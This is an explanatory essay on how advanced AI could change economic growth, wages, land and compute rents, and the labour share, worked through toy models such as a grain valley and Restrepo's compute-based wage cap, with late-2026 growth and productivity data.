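# Economic growth and income distribution when advanced AI controls scarce resources

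## Wages, rents and subsistence: the economics needed

The economics of advanced AI is the study of how output, wages, prices and ownership would change if machines could do most of the work that now earns people a living. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of economically valuable work people do, given enough compute. Compute is the capacity to run computations, and it comes from chips, data centres and electricity. An economy full of AI would therefore use a great deal of power and land, which people need too. This raises the question of what people would earn, and what they could buy, if AI did most of the work and used a large part of the power and land.

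Three questions need separate answers: what an hour of human work would pay, what income people would have from all sources, and what that income would buy at the prices they faced. A toy economy, small enough to check with a calculator, shows why answering one of these does not settle the others, as people often assume it does.

### A valley with a hundred farmers

Imagine a valley with 100 hectares of land, 100 farmers and a single product, grain. A production function is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The valley's rule, in sacks a year, is

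harvest = 10 × √(land × labour)

The 10 stands for productivity, which better seed or better ploughs would raise. With 100 hectares and 100 farmers, the harvest is 1,000 sacks.

A 101st farmer would add almost exactly 5 sacks. This extra output from one more unit of an input is the input's marginal product, and competition pushes pay towards it. As *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains, a rival will outbid any employer who pays less. No employer keeps a worker who costs more than they add, so the wage is 5 sacks. An extra hectare would also add 5 sacks, so a hectare rents for 5. Farmers get 500 sacks in total and landowners get the other 500, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to human work, is 50%. Real employers often have enough market power to pay less than the marginal product, so it is only a benchmark for actual wages.

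If the land and the number of farmers both double, the harvest also doubles, to 2,000 sacks. Economists call this constant returns to scale. But the valley cannot double its land. Doubling the harvest on the same 100 hectares takes four times as many farmers, 400 in all, and the wage falls to 2.5. Labour has decreasing returns because each extra worker has less land to work with and so adds less to the harvest than the one before.

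How much the crowding hurts depends on how easily labour can replace land, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which producers change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the price of one rises by 1% relative to the other. In the valley the elasticity is one, so workers and landowners always split the harvest equally. If a valley starts with the same 1,000 sacks but has an elasticity of one half, 400 farmers bring in only 1,600 sacks, their share drops to 20%, and the harvest can never exceed 2,000 sacks, however many farmers there are. With an elasticity of two, 400 farmers bring in 2,250 sacks and keep two thirds of them, and the harvest can keep growing more or less in step with the workforce. An elasticity above one therefore lets an economy grow on the plentiful input alone. Trammell and Korinek note that when inputs replace each other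 poorly, output eventually grows at the pace of the slowest-growing input, and the owners of that input receive nearly all the income.

Investment can expand reproducible inputs, such as machines or chips, but it can expand fixed inputs, such as land, only very slowly or not at all. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives the example of an Nvidia chip that cost around $60,000 at the time, partly because so few factories could make it. He was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. High land rents may lead builders to put up skyscrapers, but they don't create more land. Energy falls in between, since investors can add power stations, but building them takes time. A scarcity rent is the income from owning something in limited supply, beyond the cost of providing it. All 500 of the landowners' sacks are scarcity rent, and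 so is part of a chip maker's profit during a shortage, until new factories open.

### Wage, income and what income buys

If machines can do farm work exactly as well as a person, the labour input in the production function becomes effective labour, which is human and machine work added together in units of equal output. With 1,500 machines beside the 100 people, effective labour is 1,600, the harvest is 4,000 sacks, and one more worker of either kind adds 1.25 sacks. If a person needs 2.5 sacks a year to stay alive, the wage of 1.25 sacks is now half the subsistence level.

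Nobody has to go hungry, though. Leaving aside the cost of building and running the machines, the harvest comes to 40 sacks per person, four times what it was. Most of it reaches people as land rent and machine earnings. If the 100 people own the land and machines equally, each receives 38.75 sacks from them plus a wage of 1.25 sacks. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, also distinguishes low wages from low incomes. He puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three, but adds that dividends, welfare payments and charity could still give people a good life.

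Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more confident in *Life after work*, where they expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse. Their essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, but the reasoning is sound for people who own enough property, because wages are only one source of income. If 10 of the valley's 100 people own all the land and machines, each of them takes in almost 389 sacks. The other 90 get 1.25 sacks each and cannot live on it, even though the valley grows 16 times what its people need to survive. Lifting all 90 to subsistence would take 112.5 sacks, less than 3% of the harvest, but somebody would have to hand them over. Economists call such payments transfers, because the recipient gives neither work nor the use of property in return. Work is still the main source of income for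 most people, as Korinek (2024) points out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, so no real economy starts with equal ownership.

The labour share can shrink even as the wage rises. Suppose only 300 machines arrive, along with better farming methods that triple productivity. The harvest is 6,000 sacks and the wage is 7.5, which is 50% higher than at the start, yet the labour share has dropped from 50% to 12.5%. For most of the past two centuries, the labour share in industrial countries was roughly constant, according to Trammell and Korinek. Wages therefore kept pace with output, and it became natural to infer one from the other, but no law of economics keeps the share constant.

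So far people have bought only grain. Suppose each person also needs a tenth of a hectare for a house, on land just outside the fields that rents at the same rate as farmland. At the start this plot costs half a sack, which leaves a tenant 4.5 sacks out of a wage of 5. After productivity triples, a hectare rents for 30 sacks, so the plot costs 3 and a wage of 7.5 still leaves 4.5. The tenant's wage has risen by half, but the tenant eats no more than before. A farmer who owns the plot avoids the higher rent. The real wage, meaning what a wage buys of the things the worker consumes, can therefore diverge from the wage in units of output. Korinek thinks AGI could have a similar effect by making computers, robots and human labour cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

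| | 100 people | 100 people and 1,500 machines | 100 people and 300 machines, productivity tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (sacks) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Wage (sacks) | 5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Labour share | 50% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Average income from the harvest (sacks) | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Rent on a house plot (sacks) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Left from the wage after that rent (sacks) | 4.5 | nothing | 4.5 |

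### Malthus's mechanism

With 1,500 machines in the valley the wage collapsed because workers had become plentiful and land had not. The English economist Thomas Malthus described a squeeze of this kind in 1798, with people where the valley has machines. His argument takes three steps:

1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population responds to income. When people live above subsistence, they have more children and fewer of them die.
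3. Numbers therefore grow until income is back at subsistence, and there the growth stops.

Subsistence here means the income at which birth rates equal death rates, as *The Logic of the Malthusian* defines it. This can be more than bare survival requires, but this example sets it at 2.5 sacks too. The valley's 100 farmers earn 5 sacks each, so their numbers grow until there are 400 farmers earning 2.5 each. Then someone invents a plough that doubles productivity. The wage jumps back to 5, and the population grows until the wage has fallen to 2.5 again. There are now 1,600 farmers, four times as many as before the plough, and they earn no more than they did then. Landowners gain, because a hectare that rented for 10 sacks before the plough now rents for 40.

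Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put the argument into equations. Parents in their model spend a fixed fraction of income on children, and each child costs a fixed amount. Population holds steady when each adult raises exactly one child (the model gives every child a single parent), which happens when

income = cost of raising a child ÷ fraction of income spent on children

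If a child costs half a sack and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, long-run income is 2.5 sacks. Technology isn't in the formula for this income, so it affects only how many people live at that level. Ashraf and Galor found the pattern the equations imply when they compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better land and more advanced technology went with denser populations but had no statistically significant effect on income per person.

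England has the longest record of any single country. After the Black Death and later plagues, the population fell to about 2.3 million, and by the 1490s wages were at 96 on the index in CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, where 1860 is 100. By the 1610s the population had risen to 4.7 million and the index had fallen to 57. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) show in *When Did Growth Begin?* that the combination of wages and population in 1630 was almost exactly what it had been in 1300, which they take as a sign that productivity had not grown in between.

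The same work also gives reason not to take the trap too literally. A doubling of real incomes raised English population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. Because population responded so weakly to income, wages could stay well above their long-run level for generations.

### How industrial economies got out

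Part of the answer is faster productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth of output in the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important to production, rather than to these small productivity gains. Coal-powered steam engines took over work that had been done by people and animals, which depend on land for food, so the economy relied less on the fixed supply of land. Between the 1800s and the 1860s, England's population more than doubled, from 9.1 to 19.7 million, yet the wage index in CORE Econ's *Growth* rose from 72 to 100.

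Wages, however, stayed flat until about 1830, although output per worker had begun to rise in the eighteenth century. CORE Econ attributes the delay to workers' weak bargaining power. New machines displaced spinners and weavers, and those who still had jobs had too much to lose by pressing for higher pay. Wages rose once factories needed more workers, the law kept children out of factories, and workers won the vote and formed unions. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the delay to rapid population growth. Their method cannot really rule out CORE Econ's explanation, since the method would record a loss of bargaining power as slower productivity growth.

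The other part of the escape is that people chose smaller families, which broke the second of Malthus's steps. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) give a world average of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the replacement rate that keeps a population constant in the long run. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity as a whole is probably below replacement as of 2026, and that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up. The UN's central projection is that world fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Under either estimate, higher incomes no longer bring the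 large increase in workers that Malthus expected. Barnett observes that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, and most economists have drawn an optimistic lesson from that. But during those centuries people were scarce relative to the growing number of machines.

### Why copyable labour reopens the question

Korinek describes this history as a change in which input is scarce. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce and labour multiplied. In the industrial age, labour was scarce while capital multiplied, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. With AGI and capable robots, labour would multiply again, but much faster. Raising a human worker takes most of two decades, whereas the owner of an AI system can copy it onto any free chip. Machine labour can therefore grow as fast as firms can build the hardware, even if birth rates fall.

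In Malthus's argument, population stops growing when the wage falls to human subsistence. Investors, however, keep adding machines until a machine no longer earns what it costs, which may happen at a far lower wage. If a mechanical farmer costs half a sack a year to build, power and replace, the valley's wage can fall to half a sack, a fifth of what a person needs to survive.

The AI systems of late 2026 are not AGI in this sense. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, but they are less dependable at open-ended and physical work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) running at once on the most advanced models. It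 also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Korinek's simplest picture of an AGI economy leaves out land. Capital and machine labour are both reproducible, so output can grow without limit. He later lists land, energy and raw materials among the things that may stay scarce. If no input is fixed, a hundred times as much of every input yields a hundred times the output, but in the valley, where land is fixed, a hundred times the labour yields only ten times the grain.

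## Output growth when machines can do the work

Suppose for now that land and energy never run short, as in Korinek's simplest picture, and that an economy makes everything from capital and labour. Adding capital alone will not keep this economy growing for long, because capital has decreasing returns when the workforce is fixed, just as labour in the valley did when land was fixed. Machines also wear out, so a country that invests a steady share of its output eventually has so many machines that all its investment goes on replacing them. Rich countries have kept growing at about 2% a year because, as Trammell and Korinek explain, technology has kept making each worker more productive, which raises output as much as adding workers would.

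### Growth on capital alone

Whether capital can ever do without workers depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity stays constant:

output = [(A × capital)^ρ + (B × labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

A and B are the productivity of capital and of labour. If the elasticity is below one, ρ is negative, and the capital term shrinks towards zero as capital piles up. Output then creeps towards B × labour and never passes it. If the elasticity is above one, ρ is positive and the capital term swamps the other, so output ends up close to A × capital. (In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, the capital that counts is compute, and output ends up proportional to that.) Each year the capital stock gains whatever people save and invest and loses whatever wears out, which economists call depreciation. Once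 output is proportional to capital, therefore,

long-run growth rate = saving rate × A − depreciation rate

Two hypothetical economies each start with 100 units of capital and an output of 100 a year. Each year, both invest 25% of output and lose 5% of their capital to wear. Their workforces do not grow and their technology does not improve. The first has an elasticity of one half, with A at 2 and B × labour at 200. The second has an elasticity of two, with A at 0.36 and B × labour at 16.

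| Capital | Output, elasticity ½ | Growth of capital | Output, elasticity 2 | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 900 | 180 | 0% | 484 | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | never gets there | – | 4,096 | 5.2% |
| 1,000,000 | never gets there | – | 364,816 | 4.1% |

The first economy stops growing at an output of 180, where its investment of 45 just replaces the 45 units that wear out. Growth in the second also slows, but never falls below 4%, which is 25% of 0.36, or 9%, minus the 5% that wears out.

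Fast growth therefore requires a high A as well as an elasticity above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that a U.S.-like economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. At those rates, each dollar of capital has to yield 35 cents of output a year for the economy to grow by 2%. If it yielded one dollar, growth would be 15%, and if it yielded two, growth would be 35%. Forecasts of very fast growth thus depend on AI and robots being both able to do the work and cheap relative to what they produce. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, described by Trammell and Korinek, the cost of capital halves every two years, and growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheaper than workers.

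If A keeps rising, the growth rate rises with it. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate increases without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which is what many people mean by an economic singularity. Physics rules out both a literal Type II explosion and endless exponential growth, so these formulas can only describe growth until land, energy or some other input runs short.

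Current estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour no higher than one, so rich economies today resemble the first economy in the table, with technology raising B every year. AI would have to change that, though it might not take a dramatic breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines could do all human work at some cost, however high, rising wages would eventually make them worth building.

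### Tasks and weak links

A single elasticity for a whole economy is crude, because firms automate one task at a time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model around this in 2019, and Trammell and Korinek present a simplified version. In the model, output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines can do some, and people do the rest. When firms automate half of the remaining human tasks, the same workforce has half as many tasks to do, so each gets twice as many people. This raises output because human work had been the bottleneck.

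If firms automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and there is enough capital, output grows at a steady rate. Automation could therefore have continued for two centuries while growth stayed steady. We cannot infer from that record what happens when the tasks run out, after which growth in the model comes from capital alone.

Until then, the slow tasks govern the total. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. They work out how much output would rise if some tasks became completely free, with machines doing unlimited amounts of them:

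new output ÷ old output = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ in most of their work. The table gives output as a multiple of its previous level.

| What becomes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
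| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the United States about 1 or 2% richer. Companies would save what they spend on software now, and would then find that they still had to pour the concrete and nurse the patients. Unlimited free cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker does at a computer, would add 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. (Jones and Tonetti print 18%, but their formula gives 19%.)

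The 19% estimate is probably too low, even on its own assumptions. The calculation holds the amount of all other work fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work sit idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the other two thirds of the economy would have 50% more inputs, and output would rise by about 78%. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the true figure would start near 19% and rise as people changed jobs. The table also shows how much the result depends on the elasticity σ, which economists have not measured well for tasks that AI has yet to take over. If σ were one, making even a single task free would make output infinite.

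Charles Jones supports the weak-links view with the history of computing. Quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed at about 2% over that period. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

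This is good evidence about machines that do a few tasks extremely well, but weaker evidence about AI that might learn to choose the matrix. Jones and Tonetti's own history of American business also suggests this limit, because growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. However, Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to tell them which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

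Trammell and Korinek use "AGI" for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which could still leave many weak links in physical work. AI that could also do physical work would leave almost none, except in jobs where customers insist on a human. The weak-links argument therefore applies more to the years before full automation than to the years after.

### When machines do the research

Technology has so far arrived from outside these models, but people produce it, and AI could too. A common way to write the production of ideas is

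growth rate of technology = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

where c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds things up. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for others. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have picked the easy ones.

With human researchers, technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. That rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%, which is hard for a country with a shrinking population.

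When machines do the research, better technology raises output, some of the extra output buys more machines, and those machines do more research. If people are still the bottleneck in ordinary production, output and the number of research machines rise in proportion to technology. Growth then accelerates without limit if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, which fits Bloom's ratio, growth slows instead. Each time technology doubles, research effort also doubles, but ideas become eight times harder to find, so the growth rate falls to a quarter.

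Capital has a second effect that this leaves out. More machines also raise ordinary output, which pays for still more machines. If 1% more capital raises output by α%, the condition for accelerating growth becomes

λ ÷ (1 − α) > β

In rich countries α is roughly one third, the usual estimate of capital's share of income, so the left side is 1.5, well short of 3. But α rises as machines take over ordinary production, and once it passes two thirds the condition holds. If production is fully automated, α is 1 and growth explodes no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Even if natural resources received 5% of income, keeping α at 0.95, the left side would be 20. On Bloom's average figure, automating research alone would therefore not make growth explode, but automating production as well would.

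The average also covers very different industries, and those that matter most to AI look more favourable. From Bloom's data on semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek infer a λ/β of around 5, provided that chip research drew little on advances elsewhere. For AI software, a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson implies a ratio above one. Progress in those two fields could therefore speed itself up even if progress in medicine or farming could not. Trammell and Korinek also calculate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The number of virtual researchers that chips could support has been doubling about every ten months. A sudden doubling or quadrupling of research effort would speed up technology for some years, whatever the value of β.

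Automated research could raise growth less than expected for several reasons. Virtual researchers may need data that only real factories, hospitals and experiments can supply, in which case the wider economy would limit how fast research could go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weak-links argument to AI research. AI has to get cheaper to run, so that there are more automated researchers, and it also has to master more research tasks, or the people doing the remaining tasks will limit progress.

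Economists also disagree about whether Bloom's evidence supports this equation. Improving each product has taken more and more research effort, but *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that this could also happen if a growing population spreads its research over a growing number of products. Models built on that idea can have a limit on growth that extra research does not raise. In some of them the limit comes from profits, since nobody would pay to develop an invention that a better one will replace within a week.

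### Forecasts and their assumptions

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether economic data already showed signs of an approaching explosion in growth. In his simulation, according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the workforce is constant, the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth then speeds up gradually while capital takes a growing share of income. Nordhaus derived six predictions from this, among them that productivity growth should be accelerating and capital's share of income rising towards 100%. Four of the six failed, and he concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100. Either Trammell or Korinek later extended the analysis to 2025, and the conclusions did not change.

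Nordhaus's tests are a reasonable way to detect a slow growth explosion driven by capital. They are much less useful for a fast one that begins in research laboratories, because its early stages would barely show up in national accounts.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Life after work*, reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. Trammell and Korinek report that the pair saw about a 50% chance of growth becoming at least ten times faster if AGI arrived this century. Much of this literature, including Naudé's work, calls growth explosive once it reaches 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil, Besiroglu and others published in 2025, simulates the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Trammell and Korinek group it with work in which AI could take over nearly all research within several years, followed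 by rapid growth, and they warn that parts of these models are speculative.

The two most detailed simulations of 2026 give very different answers. Jones and Tonetti automate goods and research together, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 and with λ and β at the values of 1 and 3 used above. They run the model twice:

- If machines go on improving as they have across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration.
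- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. When software research is fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors is, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result in the model if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

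Both teams accept that weak links slow growth and that growth can explode once they are gone. The gap between 6 years and about 40 comes largely from how quickly human tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti base that speed on history, and even in their fast case only about 4% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year at first. Davidson and colleagues assume one whole field of research is already automated at the start and base their numbers on recent trends in AI.

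There are other reasons besides weak links to expect slow effects. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform the economy. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

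Trammell and Korinek reply that estimates like Acemoglu's cover the production of goods and services but leave out research, where AI may matter most. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks Jones's main scenarios automate work too late and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

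Slow adoption seems the strongest of the sceptical arguments for the next decade, since it applies even to AI that is good at everything. It is less convincing over several decades, because new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that do not, and AI that could do every job could also do the reorganising. None of the models shows that growth stays slow once machines can do all the work, but they differ on how long that takes.

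### Growth in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if the pace lasted all year. The agency first estimated the annual rate at 3.4%, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. Quarterly growth varies widely. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the following quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year.

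Productivity is a better guide because it measures output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a preliminary estimate of 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4% on 8 December. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But growth has averaged 2.2% since 1947, so the recent improvement has only brought it back close to its long-run average.

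The 4.3% growth in the third quarter is weak evidence of explosive growth, because one strong quarter may be noise and investment drove much of the acceleration. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive, so a construction boom can lift growth for a while even if AI disappoints. The labour share was also the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Nordhaus's model would produce a falling labour share, but the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

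The productivity figures count against one scenario. Jones and Tonetti's fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, and the American economy has not been on that path. It could still join that path later, and ordinary growth today is weak evidence about what happens after that. In their slower case, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Trammell and Korinek stress that a growth explosion that began with automated research might come with hardly any warning, because research is a small part of the economy until its results spread. It would help to know how many tasks firms have stopped paying people to do, and how fast that number is rising. Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT because no statistical agency publishes such a count.

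## What human work is paid when compute can do all of it

In the valley, what people could earn once machines could do every task depended on land. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) leaves land out and assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, wages stay above zero permanently and may even rise, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

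### Bottlenecks and everything else

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks. People and compute can both work on a task, and their contributions add up:

work done = hours of human work + compute used ÷ α

α (alpha) is the compute needed to replicate one hour of a person's work. If an hour of teaching takes 50 units of compute, then 10 hours from teachers and 200 units of compute make 14 hours of teaching. If machines cannot do a task at all, its α is infinite. In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every task, though for some tasks it may be so high that nobody would bother to automate them. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy machines use along with the compute. His other premise is that compute grows without limit.

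He then divides tasks into bottlenecks and supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if, when people and machines do only a fixed amount of it, output eventually stops growing or the task's price rises without limit. His candidates include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever on a fixed amount of it while its price stays bounded. His examples are crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support, and he suspects that the work of academic economists is also supplementary.

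Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. If only people repaired power lines and their number never changed, the price of an hour's repair would keep climbing as compute expanded the rest of the economy. Compute could do the same work at a high but finite cost, so the price of human repair would eventually pass that cost and firms would switch. With supplementary work, the price may never reach the cost of using compute, and if it doesn't, people keep the job permanently. Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work is supplementary.

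### Adding people to compute

A small example shows what this does to pay. An economy needs two kinds of work, both bottlenecks:

output = 20 × √(design × assembly)

An example economy has 100 workers who can either design or assemble. Without compute, half do each job, and together they produce 1,000 units of output and earn 10 units each. Then AGI arrives, and it takes 1 unit of compute to replace a designer and 4 to replace an assembler.

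A person who assembles now frees 4 units of compute for other uses, while a person who designs frees only 1. All 100 workers therefore do best in assembly, where they are worth as much as 400 extra units of compute. Once the economy has more than 400 units of its own, we can treat people and compute as one pool. The best plan spends half the pool on each kind of work. A pool of 8 units, for example, pays for 4 of design and 1 of assembly, which makes 40 units of output, or 5 for each unit in the pool. A pool twice as large does twice as much of both, so

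output = 5 × (compute + 400)

Restrepo shows that any economy with constant returns to scale ends up with output of this form if all its work is a bottleneck:

output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers)

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

The formula for a worker's wage multiplies A by the compute needed to replicate their work. A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is also what a unit of compute earns. If a worker could do several tasks, the formula uses the one that would take the most compute to replicate. The formula is a cap on everyone's pay, because people in supplementary jobs that firms don't automate earn less than it gives, and at a higher wage firms would automate those jobs too.

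| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 20 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 52,000 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,002,000 | 20 | 0.04% |

The wage doubles and then stops rising. An extra unit of compute here adds its own output without making workers more productive, unlike the machines of the industrial age. Total wages stay at 2,000 while output grows with compute, so the labour share tends to zero even though nobody's pay has fallen.

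How soon this would happen depends on how much compute it takes to match a person. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so matching 8 billion people would take between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22. Capacity would have to grow 800-fold to 800,000-fold before Restrepo's formula implied a labour share below one half. If capacity doubled every ten months, the rate Trammell and Korinek report, that would take roughly 8 to 16 years. At Restrepo's long-run figure for compute, 10^54, the labour share would be smaller than one part in 10^26.

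Wages can keep rising if compute also does research. In a second version of the model, better technology raises the value of everything in the pool, including people. Technology then grows at 1/β times the growth rate of compute, where β again measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With β at 3 and compute growing by 30% a year, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 40%. Restrepo's equation for output implies that wages would also grow by 10% a year. Because output would grow faster than wages, workers' share of income would still go to zero.

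### From the price of a chip to a wage

Hourly rental prices for compute allow a rough estimate of the cap in dollars. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At its peak, the chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, the bottom of Restrepo's range for a brain.

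| Operations a second to match a brain | H100 chips | Hourly wage cap | Cap for a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $5,480 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | $54,800 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 | $548,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | $5.48 million |

The implied wage ranges from less than a living wage in any rich country to several times a star surgeon's pay. Restrepo is inconsistent about the low estimate of the brain's computing power, which he puts at 10^16 elsewhere in the paper. The brain is also only a proxy for α, the compute needed to do a person's work. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums with a tiny fraction of the operations the clerk's brain uses, while current AI cannot do some jobs with any number of chips.

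The rent figure is no more certain. EconoTimes also reports a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows H100 rents of $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. One-year contracts cost less, but their price rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes that rise to a rush to buy chips, so part of today's rent is a scarcity rent. The price of a chip-hour is also a poor guide to the price of the work done in it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents moved in the opposite direction in 2026 from the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill by.

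A deeper problem with multiplying today's rent by a guess about α is that the two numbers depend on each other. Suppose better software halves the compute needed for both design and assembly. Each unit of compute now does twice as much work, so A rises from 5 to 10. Replacing an assembler takes 2 units instead of 4, so the cap is still 20 (10 × 2). If one H100 could do everything a skilled worker does, firms would pay far more than $2.74 an hour for it, at least until something other than chips ran short. Today's rent reflects what AI can do today, but the cap depends on what compute would earn in an economy where it could do everything.

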